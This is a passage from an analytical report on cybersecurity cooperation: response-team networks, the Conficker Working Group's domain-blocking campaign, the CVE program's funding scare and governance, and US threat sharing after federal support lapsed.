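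Capacity is also uneven among countries. A country without a working team can serve attackers as a base, a weakest-link problem that is one reason CERT/CC helped other countries start teams. In 2003 the Australian and Japanese teams used the same argument when they asked Asia-Pacific governments to pay for training in poorer countries. The two regional liaisons in FIRST's Africa initiative worked with at least 70 teams in two years. Britain's government funds that initiative, and Germany's foreign ministry is supporting a similar one in West Africa. If either government changed its priorities, the teams would remain but might lose their training. A $3,000 fee is also a much larger burden for a new team in a poor country than for an airline.

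The evidence that FIRST makes responses faster is mostly testimony. Slayton and Clarke drew on interviews with 17 early leaders, who know the events well but also have reason to think highly of what they built. When the Melissa virus spread around the world in March 1999, FIRST was slow, taking almost four days to collect its members' reports and put together a global picture. Many teams simply republished CERT/CC's advisory, so the network still depended heavily on one center.

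More recent figures, such as the 33-plus training sessions in 2025, measure activity. In 2026 a special interest group finished a set of measures covering every kind of service a response team offers, which could eventually produce better evidence. A fair test would compare how quickly similar organizations recover from the same attack with and without a member team. It would also have to account for wealth, since richer places tend to have both more teams and better equipment.

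Politics is the hardest limit on coordination among response teams. In 1999 Kossakowski and Moira West-Brown of CERT/CC wrote that no single organization was likely to win the trust of every nation, and called for coordination among many bodies. A world controller for incident response is therefore unrealistic, but separate teams are also subject to governments. A national team that belongs to a security agency may learn about a flaw before the maker has fixed it, and the same government's hackers could use it. Other teams can protect themselves only by sharing less with that team, which slows the network for everyone.

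Teams have sometimes cooperated while their governments quarreled. Hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese sites over wartime grievances, for example after the Japanese prime minister visited the Yasukuni shrine. In 2004 the Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams held a joint exercise anyway, a year before their governments officially agreed that they should cooperate.

Such conflicts have also affected FIRST. It suspended Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, after the United States restricted exports to it. FIRST is an American corporation and has to obey American law, whatever its members in other countries want. It later suspended its Russian and Belarusian members after Russia invaded Ukraine. These suspensions followed from conflicts between states, unlike Ostrom's graduated sanctions, which punish people for breaking the group's rules.

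The computers a suspended team looks after stay on the internet. A hijacked machine in Minsk can still be used to attack a hospital in Ghana, and the Ghanaian team has one less place to ask for help.

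## The group that contained the Conficker worm, 2008 to 2010

The group that fought the Conficker worm formed in roughly two weeks in early 2009, when the worm had already infected millions of Windows computers. By comparison, a response team needs about seven months to join FIRST. The group had no budget, no staff and no power to give orders. It kept the worm's author from reaching most of the infected computers but failed to clean them. The fullest account is the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), an evaluation that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned.

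### How the worm received its instructions

On October 23, 2008, Microsoft released an emergency fix for a Windows flaw that let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. Four weeks later an unknown person or group released Conficker, a worm that exploited the flaw. A monitoring system at SRI International, a nonprofit research institute, recorded about 3,000 infected machines an hour trying to break in, and 115,000 an hour by the next morning. In January 2009 the security company Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the fix. By then a second version was also spreading through USB sticks and weak passwords.

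The infected machines formed a botnet. As long as they could receive instructions, the worm's author could use them to send spam, steal data or flood websites with traffic. Defenders can easily block a fixed address, so the worm used a formula to generate 250 new random-looking domain names every day, and each machine tried that day's names. The author had the same formula and only needed to register one of the names and put new instructions there.

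Researchers extracted the formula from the worm's code, so they could calculate future lists. If they registered the names before the worm's author did, they could direct infected machines to their own servers, called sinkholes, which recorded each machine's address. The sinkholes couldn't tell the machines to delete the worm, because it accepted only instructions with the author's digital signature. Because the author needed only one free name, the defenders had to register all 250 every day for as long as infected machines remained.

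### From private purchases to a working group

This defense had recently failed against another botnet, Srizbi. The security company FireEye registered its names for about two weeks but could not afford to continue, and the criminals regained control. In January 2009 the company Support Intelligence was registering 500 of Conficker's names a day at its own expense. Piscitello, a member of ICANN's security staff, recalls in the history *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) that even with contributions from Microsoft and others, the effort depended too heavily on one person.

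On January 28, Support Intelligence asked ICANN for financial help, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks botnets, set up an email list for the people working on the worm. On February 3, several of them met in Atlanta with ICANN's senior managers, the FBI and the companies behind .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. These companies are registries, which keep the master list of names under a top-level domain such as .com. A registry can withhold a name from sale, which is much cheaper than having someone buy it. The companies agreed to do this, and ICANN waived the fees it normally required for each name, which nobody had asked it to do before.

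The second version of the worm also used three country domains, including China's. The defenders worried that China would not cooperate, but its authorities agreed soon after a public holiday. Some analysts say the authorities even took over names that already had owners, without checking them first.

Microsoft announced the Conficker Working Group on February 12, 2009, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009), the group had by then registered every domain name the worm would generate over the next ten days.

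Members also had to check for domain names that already belonged to someone. On March 13, for example, the worm was due to contact a domain owned by Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected machines might have overwhelmed the airline's website. Southwest redirected the domain to one of the group's sinkholes. When members could not verify that a site was legitimate, its registry or the company that sold the name took it down. The few owners who complained of mistakes got their sites back quickly, but no court or regulator reviewed the takedowns beforehand.

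### Fifty thousand names a day

In late February, researchers found a version, usually called Conficker C, that would generate 50,000 domain names a day starting April 1. The names fell under more than 100 top-level domains (Microsoft gives 110, and the Rendon Group gives both 110 and 116). The working group had less than three weeks to recruit registries in over 100 countries.

Most of the new domains were country codes, such as .in for India. SecurityWeek notes that their registries generally have no formal relationship with ICANN and often have to follow local laws. ICANN could waive contract terms for the companies behind .com and .biz, but it could only ask the country registries for help. It had never tried to contact all of them in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong. Its staff sent each registry a list of the names to block. Some registries refused to act without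 a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The Rendon Group reports that the vast majority cooperated, while Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* claims that all 110 did.

Blocking was close to a weakest-link good, because one registry's refusal could have let the worm's author reach almost every infected machine. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so a single unblocked name would reach about 1 percent of the machines in a day. But if the names were spread evenly over 110 domains, each domain would have about 455 a day. If one registry refused to block its names and the author bought all 455, about 99 percent of the machines would try at least one of them.

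Small mistakes mattered more with the older versions, because the machines they infected tried every domain name on the list. In March, human error left two names unregistered (the Rendon Group says three in another passage). Despite the group's efforts, the worm's author moved nearly a million machines to version C.

April 1 passed quietly, but machines with version C could also pass updates directly to one another without using domain names. About a week later the worm's author used this route, which the domain blocking did not affect, to install a spam program and fake antivirus software that frightened people into paying for it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) write in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that close to a million people bought the fake software, for $50 to $100 each. About as many machines had version C, so the sellers probably reached many of the buyers in other ways. In 2011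 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people connected with the scheme.

### Volunteers who knew one another

The Rendon Group's report lists 30 member organizations in the Conficker Working Group, including Microsoft, Cisco, Facebook, antivirus companies, registries and the Georgia Institute of Technology. Most early members knew one another from previous efforts, and one estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the names would be the same as in those efforts. Newcomers could join if someone they knew in the group's circles vouched for them. This was faster than FIRST's admission process, which involved site visits and votes, but it left out people who could have helped. One researcher who joined more than a month late said that "nobody invited us".

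By late March the email list had at least 300 people, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into smaller teams for analyzing the worm, blocking domain names, managing sinkhole data, cleaning machines and dealing with the press. About a dozen mostly self-selected people made the main decisions by consensus. T.J. Campana of Microsoft led them at first, followed by Rodney Joffe of the registry company Neustar, but neither could give orders.

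Members also competed in business. The sinkhole data identified infected companies, which were potential customers for anyone selling cleanup services. The group therefore stored the data at Georgia Tech, which members regarded as neutral, and set rules for access.

Registries were expected to block the domain names on a daily list that the researchers calculated. Members checked whether registries had done so, and Microsoft describes a later automatic system that raised an alert before an unblocked name came into use. Nobody could penalize a registry for missing a name. One member said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because people would quit. The group depended most on ICANN, which could waive the fees and had staff who could reach registries around the world.

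Governments played a small part. Law enforcement agencies from several countries put people on the email lists but did not formally contribute. US-CERT, the American government's response team, joined only in mid-March. The US government did fund the research at SRI, whose quick analysis of version C helped the group prepare for April. But members complained that they gave the government information and got little back, and one described its role, with some exaggeration, as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Some members still wanted the US government to stay in the background, because a leading role might have made other countries less willing to help.

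### The members' verdict

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Conficker Working Group. All but one called the working group a definite or qualified success at slowing the worm and keeping its author from using it for a major attack. Those who saw cleaning infected machines as a goal described that effort with phrases such as "absolute failure".

The 15 interviewees were judging their own work. They and other core members reviewed the draft, and core members helped write the recommendations. None of the interviewees represented a government, an internet provider or the owners of infected machines. The praise also concerns an attack that never happened, and nobody knows whether the worm's author planned one. The Rendon Group says the author did not seem to have tried very hard and that the publicity may have scared him off. Interviewees thought a determined author would have found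 a gap.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the author lost contact with machines running the older versions. Millions of them kept contacting the sinkholes, and there was no sign after March 2009 that the author had sent them anything new. The members' admission of failure is also more credible than the praise, because they had little reason to exaggerate it.

The main recommendations were that future groups hire two or three people to track tasks and set up a leadership team with a formal way of making decisions. The group's volunteers, many of whom had full-time jobs, had struggled to find time to double-check the lists. Some interviewees thought that paid staff might have prevented some of the March errors, but others doubted it. The members still wanted to make decisions by consensus without a hierarchy, and none recommended a standing organization to handle all threats.

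A small staff would probably have been worth the cost, but it would have had no more power over an unwilling registry than the volunteers had. Piscitello makes a similar point about formal structures and concludes that future responses may need both formal and voluntary arrangements. ICANN did create a procedure that lets its contracted registries request a quick waiver during a security emergency.

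Long campaigns also exhaust volunteers. When the Rendon Group asked whether the community could have fought two threats of this size at once, one member said there was "no chance". Another thought the Zeus botnet had grown so large partly because everyone was busy with Conficker. According to The Register's *Conficker's 6m strong botnet confounds security probes* (2010), the core members were still meeting every two weeks that August, but several registries had stopped cooperating. Joffe warned that criminals could now register some of the domain names and collect the addresses of machines whose defenses the worm had switched off.

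### Why cleaning was harder than blocking

The group needed about 100 registries to block the domain names, and each registry could automate the work once it had a list. Nobody had to find the owner of an infected machine or touch the machine. Members could also spot an unblocked name before the worm's author had a chance to use it.

Cleaning infected computers depended on millions of owners, most of whom had little reason to act. The worm used so little computing power that people rarely noticed it. It disabled security updates and blocked websites that offered help, and a company that cleaned its computers could be reinfected by one USB stick. Companies could make money by cleaning the computers of a particular provider's customers, but nobody would pay to clean the whole internet.

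Defenders could not legally clean infected machines without their owners' permission. Joffe complained in 2009 that laws meant to stop criminals from running programs on other people's computers also prevented researchers from releasing a program to disable the worm. But the worm had infected hospital equipment, among other things, where a flawed cure could have done harm. Robert Morris's 1988 worm did damage even though he meant it to be harmless.

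Successful blocking also made cleaning seem less urgent. An internet provider has to pay staff to contact and help infected customers, and it may see little point in this if the botnet no longer has a controller. But the machines were still vulnerable. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's sinkhole records with those of GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet. About 15 percent of the internet addresses in the GameoverZeus records also appeared in Conficker's, or 6 percent when they compared the records day by day.

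Their study is also an independent check on the members' verdict. They used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 for 62 countries. They counted addresses by the hour because many providers regularly give customers new ones, so a weekly count would include some machines several times. They also adjusted for each country's number of broadband subscribers.

Infections peaked around the end of 2010 in most countries, then fell by 37 percent a year in the median country. At that rate, six million infected machines would fall to about 950,000 after four years. Nearly a million were still infected six years after the worm appeared. In many countries, infections fell more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions the worm depended on, so the owners of infected machines seem to have been slower than others to replace them.

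Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centers to pass infection data to internet providers and help customers clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries had better cleanup rates. If the centers had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one they observed would still arise by chance 54 percent of the time. With so few such countries, the test could have missed a modest benefit. Most of Germany's response to Conficker also came before its center opened in 2010.

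Differences in wealth and software mattered more. Countries where many people used unlicensed software had peak infection rates about 5.5 times as high as countries where few did, after allowing for their general level of computer development. Users of pirated copies often turn off automatic updates for fear of losing the software. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommend installing security updates by default, even on unlicensed copies. Default updates would reach people who ignore warnings. Two North American internet providers told them that some customers had ignored repeated notices and others had caught the worm again soon after removing it.

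Finland had consistently low infection rates. Its national response team, telecommunications regulator and main internet providers had been working together since 2005, several years before the worm appeared, to notify owners of infected computers and clean the machines. Finland is also a rich country with good computer skills, so it is unclear from its record how much this cooperation contributed.

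## The shared catalogue of software vulnerabilities and its single funder

Antivirus companies used different names for the Conficker worm, including Downadup and Kido, but the Windows flaw it exploited had a single number, CVE-2008-4250. An administrator could search for that number, find Microsoft's fix, a scanner's warning and a response team's advice, and know that they all concerned the same flaw.

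The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program has catalogued publicly known software flaws since 1999, giving each one a number. Hundreds of organizations now issue the numbers, but only the US government has ever paid for the program. In April 2025 the government came within a day of letting the contract to run it lapse.

### From discovery to published record

Suppose a researcher finds that a hospital scheduling program will run any command a stranger types into its login page, and she reports the flaw to the program's maker. If the maker is a CVE numbering authority, an organization with the right to issue numbers within an agreed scope, its staff confirm the flaw and reserve a number made up of the year and a serial number. The public catalogue shows only that the number is reserved, so attackers learn nothing useful. When the maker releases a fix, it publishes the record, which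 describes the flaw, lists the affected versions and links to more information.

If a program's maker is not a numbering authority, the person reporting the flaw can request a number from an authority whose scope covers the program, such as GitHub for many open-source projects or a national response team. If no scope fits, an authority of last resort can issue the number.

Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then copy the record into their National Vulnerability Database. They add a severity score from 0 to 10, the type of weakness, and a standard product name that a scanner can match against the hospital's list of software. The scanner finds the program, and the hospital's technicians install the fix.

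A CVE number identifies a flaw and has little to do with how dangerous it is. As the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* explains, the number is valuable because software makers, scanners, defenders and regulators can all use it to refer to the same flaw. This makes the catalogue close to a best-shot good, because once one good catalogue exists, everyone can use it and a second adds little. Other countries therefore had little reason to pay while the United States did.

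### Numbering authorities, roots and the board

The program has grown from 26 numbering authorities to more than 500, according to Chris Butera of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in a July 2026 FIRST podcast. Most authorities are companies that number flaws in their own products. Organizations called roots recruit and supervise groups of authorities, as Japan's response team does for Japanese organizations. The two top-level roots above them are CISA and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government.

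MITRE also operates the program day to day under a contract with CISA. A board of 24 people advises it, but CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that MITRE has the final say over operations. The numbering authorities are nested much as Elinor Ostrom's eighth principle describes, and most have their own staff and budgets. They can publish records without federal approval, but they depend on MITRE to run the common system and on CISA to pay MITRE.

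A company that assigns catalogue numbers to flaws in its own products has a reason to deny that a bug is a flaw. A researcher who disagrees can appeal to the root above the company and then to the top-level root, as can anyone who objects to a published record. If they and the authority still disagree, the record can stay in the catalogue with a "disputed" label, which lets defenders act on the warning while the argument continues. The program can also reject a record that should never have existed.

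The program can also withdraw an authority's right to issue numbers, but this is a blunt penalty for careless work. If a company loses the right because its records have too little detail, another authority has to take over its products or flaws in them may go without numbers, and a record with little detail is usually more useful than none.

Monitoring is also weak. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, said that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records lack a machine-readable software identifier (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said that the program could already measure much of its own quality but does not share the results. If it published them, defenders could see which authorities write poor records, and embarrassment might partly serve as a milder sanction.

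### The funding scare of April 2025

On April 15, 2025, the journalist Brian Krebs shared a letter in which a MITRE vice president, Yosry Barsoum, warned the board that the contract would expire the next day. Government Technology reports that it did expire on April 16, and that CISA confirmed later that day that it had restored the funding. CISA said it had used an option in the contract the night before. According to The Record, the contract was worth $57.8 million and the option ran until March 16, 2026.

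Losing the program would mainly have disrupted the numbering of new flaws. With no one running the common system, two organizations might have numbered the same flaw differently, or given one number to two flaws. Copies of the published records would have survived, because anyone can download them. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, therefore overstated the loss a little when she compared it to "tearing out the card catalog from every library at once", as eSecurity Planet reported.

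The board had almost no warning. Lyons, a reporter at The Register, quoted a critic who accused CISA of not being truthful with the board and called the episode "a game of chicken on who pays". Several groups began to prepare for a world without the program:

- Board members announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit that would reduce the program's reliance on one government.
- Luxembourg's computer incident response center launched GCVE, which The Stack described as a decentralized approach. Each participating organization gets its own prefix and issues numbers under it without asking a central office.
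- The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, developed a vulnerability database that has since opened.
- VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers, so that it could keep issuing them for a while if the system faltered.

Brian Behlendorf, a founder of the Apache web server project, doubted that anyone could now count on American money, even with a signed contract and finished work. In a message to a security mailing list, *CVE program averts swift end* (Behlendorf, 2025), he compared the remedy to RAID, which spreads data over several disks so that the data survives if one fails.

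### The contract and the program's governance in late 2026

The option ended in March 2026 without another crisis. CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and the minutes of a January 21 board meeting record an assurance that there would be "no funding cliff in March". Pete Allor, a board member and cofounder of the CVE Foundation, told CSO Online that the program now had its own funding, which he called "a huge change" from competing for whatever was left over in CISA's budget.

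Outsiders cannot check how secure the funding is. MITRE has refused to show the contract even to a board member who asked for it repeatedly, and a freedom of information request was still unanswered in March. The amount, the end date and any performance targets are secret. So the board, which is supposed to represent the people who depend on the catalogue, doesn't know what MITRE has promised the funder.

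CISA wants to keep its role. In its September 2025 strategy, the agency wrote that the program should move from a "Growth Era" to one focused on trust, responsiveness and data quality (CISA, 2025). It also argued against handing the program to a private body, saying that private entities put shareholder value ahead of national security. The CVE Foundation has no shareholders, so this objection applies less to it than to a company, but a foundation could come to depend on donations from the software makers whose flaws it lists. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* reports that CISA was evaluating ways to diversify the funding.

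Others want to share control more widely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a global catalogue that several governments would fund and support, with more open and inclusive governance than the present program. *Strengthening the CVE Program Tech Accord Statement*, from the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, also calls for more international cooperation and notes that the program relies heavily on American oversight and money.

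In Congress, supporters of CISA's role in the catalogue planned to write that role into law through an amendment to the 2027 defense bill, according to *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The law would make it harder for the agency to drop the program quietly, but it would also tie the catalogue more closely to one country.

On September 23, 2026, CISA published a white paper on a "Quality Era" for the CVE program, covering governance, participation, infrastructure and the content of records. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) lists possible measures of success, such as how quickly the program makes decisions and how many conflicts of interest it resolves. The white paper sets no targets or deadlines (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global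 CVE Program*). Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype welcomed the plan but said he would believe in a Quality Era when he saw better data. In November, *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still reported criticism of the program as a single point of failure.

CISA has also had its budget and staff cut, and by March it had gone more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director. The program's funding looks safer than it did in 2025, even though the agency that provides it looks weaker.

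### The surge in reported flaws

The program must handle far more records than anyone expected. The forecasts are easy to misread because FIRST's work in February produced two different figures for 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Records for the year | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| February | 59,427 | Median of FIRST's forecast, with a 90 percent range of 30,012 to 117,673 |
| February | 43,757 | Sum of the monthly forecasts that FIRST later compared with actual counts |
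| June | about 66,000 or 68,000 | FIRST's revision, in its press release and its blog |
| September 18 | more than 67,000 | Records already published |
| September | about 96,000 | Projection for the full year by the website CVEForecast.org |

Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reported the median of FIRST's forecast. In June, FIRST announced that the count was running 46 percent above its forecast, but that comparison used a figure lower than the median. The revised forecast of 66,000 was only about 11 percent above the median. The more serious surprise was that the number of published records later passed 66,000 with more than three months left in the year.

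The data behind the surge point to changes in cataloguing, though FIRST's announcement and press reports such as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributed much of it to AI. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026), Gamblin, who works on FIRST's forecasts, counted 20,293 records from January to April, 6,420 more than forecast. GitHub published 4,313 of them, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, largely because it was giving CVE numbers to flaws it had already listed under its own numbers. VulnCheck's total rose from 26 to 837 because it numbered flaws that nobody else had claimed.

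These two organizations' combined growth of 4,339 records equals about two-thirds of the overshoot, so other causes must have contributed, although Gamblin writes that the two explain it "almost entirely". Flaws found by AI made up less than 1 percent of all records through April, but they were important in some projects. For example, a single version of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 old bugs that Anthropic's models had found.

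The growth since then is harder to attribute to housekeeping. Researchers at Google counted 5,045 new records in January and 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Gamblin's revised model had predicted about 5,500 for August. The number of additional flaws found by AI is unknown because CVE records have no standard tag for AI discovery. The count also excludes flaws that cloud companies find with AI and fix on their own servers without requesting a CVE number.

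### Whether the danger grew as well

FIRST said in June that exploitable risk remained flat despite the surge. Gamblin's evidence was a forecast of records from GitHub and VulnCheck between May and December. He called a flaw actionable if it was on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to use, or if FIRST's scoring system put the chance of exploitation above 10 percent. He expected 47 of GitHub's 7,773 records and 22 of VulnCheck's 3,027 to qualify.

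Google's figures support part of this. Attackers had exploited only 0.23 percent of the flaws published in 2026. The share hardly changed from 2025, when it was about 0.26 percent, based on Google's count of 127 exploited flaws and the total of 48,185 records that Trend Micro (2026) reports for that year.

The number of dangerous flaws did rise. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, about 18 a month, up from about 11 a month in 2025. Those it rated high risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in those eight months. Hospital technicians' workload depends on the number of flaws they have to fix rather than their share of the catalogue, so the claim that risk is flat no longer holds for them. Some of the increase may be because Google became better at spotting attacks.

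Most of the growth came from flaws that were already public when attackers used them. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to turn fixes and announcements into working attacks faster. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and a group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week. The catalogue helps defenders find out what to fix, but attackers can read it too, so its value depends on defenders acting first.

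AI can also fill the catalogue with false records. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 records from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented records still reached the US government's database. Submitters lose almost nothing by filing false reports that authorities then spend time checking.

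### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

The National Vulnerability Database has had trouble keeping up since early 2024, when NIST sharply cut back on adding scores and product names to records and a backlog built up. An April 2025 article in The Stack described the database as arguably in a worse crisis than the CVE program. Submissions to the database rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were about a third higher than a year earlier.

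FIRST's June estimate works out to 181 new records a day. If the analysts could process 150 a day, the backlog would grow by more than 11,000 in a year. Unprocessed records are still public, but scanners may be unable to match them to the affected products. Gamblin calls these gaps "blind spots" and advises security teams to check whether the database is keeping up with new records.

In August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernize the database for AI, with comments due by October 13 (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). CISA already adds information to some records through a project called Vulnrichment. In 2025 it said it wanted to work with industry and other governments so that more organizations could do the same. The CVE program ran a pilot from April to July 2026 in which software suppliers added data to records.

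Spreading this work over many organizations makes sense, because a supplier knows its own products better than an analyst at NIST. It also makes quality harder to control. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) acknowledged during the pilot that the program had no general policy or criteria for such contributors. If one contributor scores a flaw 4 and another scores it 9, a hospital has to decide which score to trust.

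### Several catalogues or one

Carlisle and Gruby count redundancy among the advantages of polycentric governance, but a shared vulnerability number is an unusual case because much of its value comes from everyone using the same one. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, warned in April 2025 that rival catalogues would create "split-standards" and defeat the purpose of the program.

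Splitting the catalogue could help attackers even if staff matched almost every entry, because attackers need only a few unlinked flaws. Suppose two catalogues each number the same 96,000 flaws in a year, and staff match 98 percent of the entries correctly. For the other 1,920 flaws, a hospital's scanner might use one number while the maker's notice uses another that nobody has linked to it.

Most of the backup plans from 2025 avoid this problem, because they keep the CVE number. The CVE Foundation wanted to run the existing program under different management, and VulnCheck reserved numbers in the existing series. The European database is built on CVE numbers, so it is a useful second place to look up a flaw but would not by itself protect Europe if the numbering stopped.

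GCVE would protect users better against that failure, since its participants can issue numbers regardless of what the US government does. It also accepts existing CVE numbers under a separate prefix, so users would not lose the old records. But because participants number flaws independently, several may number the same flaw, and nobody has the job of merging the duplicates. GCVE would therefore work better as an emergency system than as a permanent replacement.

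The most useful form of redundancy would be a second operator, funded by several governments, that could take over the same series of numbers. The hard part would be agreeing before a crisis on how to share control, including who decides when the first operator has failed. Without that agreement, both operators might issue numbers at once. Hundreds of authorities can find and describe flaws independently, while one series of numbers connects their work. This division is similar to the split between patrol and laboratories in Elinor Ostrom's police studies.

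That agreement has become less likely as the danger has receded. Once the funding looked secure, the CVE Foundation began to reconsider its plans. "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?" Allor said. Interest has lasted longer in Europe, where some organizations do not want to send technical data directly to a system that the US government pays for. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. CSO Online reports discussions about changing the act to refer to an identifier managed by ENISA instead of the CVE number. If that identifier were separate, companies selling the same product in Europe and America, and their customers, would have to track two numbers for each flaw.

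## Threat sharing in the United States when federal support is withdrawn

An administrator can learn from a CVE listing that a software flaw exists, but to learn that criminals are using it against county governments this week, she has to hear from someone who has seen the attacks. In the United States, much of this information has passed through an automated feed of threat data and a center for state and local governments, both funded by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A 2015 law has also protected companies that share such information. On September 30, 2025, the law expired and the center lost its federal funding, while CISA was losing about a third of its staff.

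### What defenders share and why they hold back

Suppose a county clerk enters her password on a fake login page. The county's technicians can share indicators, which are technical traces such as the page's address. Other offices' software can block these within seconds, but the attackers can set up a new page the same afternoon. The technicians can also describe the attackers' tactics, such as breaking into a supplier's mailbox and then replying to a real conversation. Tactics take longer to explain but stay useful longer, because it is harder for attackers to change a method than an address. Finally, the technicians can warn neighboring counties that they will probably be attacked next.

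A company in the county's position has reasons not to share threat data. The data may include customers' details, which could lead to a lawsuit. A regulator could treat the report as evidence of poor security, and a journalist could obtain it from the government and damage the company's reputation. Rivals might use the news to attract its customers, and regular exchanges with those rivals could lead to an antitrust complaint.

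Companies would still free-ride without these risks. Suppose a report costs a company 5 units in staff time and legal risk and is worth 1 unit to each of 40 other companies. Even if a law removes the legal risk and cuts the cost to 1 unit, the company still loses by reporting unless it gets something in return, such as the other companies' reports.

### Membership and legal protection

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership body, usually for one industry, that collects threat reports from its members and sends them warnings. Companies have a reason to join because outsiders don't get the warnings. Membership alone doesn't make anyone contribute, though, since members can read the warnings without reporting anything themselves.

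The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces the legal risk of reporting threats. It allows companies to share threat information with one another and with the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The Act shields them from liability and antitrust claims and exempts what they share from federal and state disclosure rules. It also restricts how regulators can use the information, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In return, companies must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. Congress gave the Act an end date because of worries about the powers it contains, according to Lawfare (2025).

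The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice write the guidance, and inspectors general have audited the federal agencies' part every two years. Sharing is voluntary, so nobody can punish a company for not sharing. A separate 2022 law will require some companies to report serious incidents. The rule implementing it missed its October 2025 deadline and was still under White House review in November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

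### The federal automated exchange

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing program began in 2016. A participant signs an agreement and connects a server, which then receives indicators and defensive measures from the other participants in real time. The service is free and hides the name of whoever supplied an indicator, which should reduce the fear of embarrassment. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures:

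| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
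| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants fell by 56 percent and the volume of indicators by 93 percent. These declines were largely separate, since most of the participants left in 2021 and the volume fell a year later. In a 2024 report quoted by The Record, the inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The volume fell largely because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns.

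The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single participant, a private security platform that joined that March. It supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to everyone and 83 percent of those in the federal collection. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the platform probably put the same ones in both collections and the yearly total counted them twice. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

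The number of participants is a rough measure of reach, because an ISAC counts as one participant even if it passes the data on to thousands of members. But the number fell while the Act's legal protection was in force and the service was free, so those two things were not enough to keep participants. Federal agencies held back too, although they have no competitors or shareholders. The Act does little to address the reasons CISA officials gave the inspector general, which were that some agencies did not want to spend staff time preparing data for outsiders and others thought they had nothing of value to add.

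Data quality was another problem. Defense One's *CISA's Cyber Info-Sharing Program Didn't Always Deliver, Watchdog Says* (2022) reported that participants did not always get the information they needed to act on a threat. CISA officials said participants were less concerned about the volume of data than about the difficulty of finding what was relevant to their sector. Some security devices can hold only a limited number of indicators, so a hospital that fills them with threats to banks may leave out threats to hospitals. In 2022, CISA added a score to help participants filter the data. In 2024, it stopped sharing classified indicators because it judged that any successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff.

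Official judgments of timeliness are more favorable. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that federal agencies generally shared indicators in a timely and adequate way. For the Department of Homeland Security, the finding relied on a sample of 34 unclassified indicators and measures from two years. "Timely" meant in real time or as quickly as operations allowed, so an indicator could be on time even if the attacker had already moved to another server.

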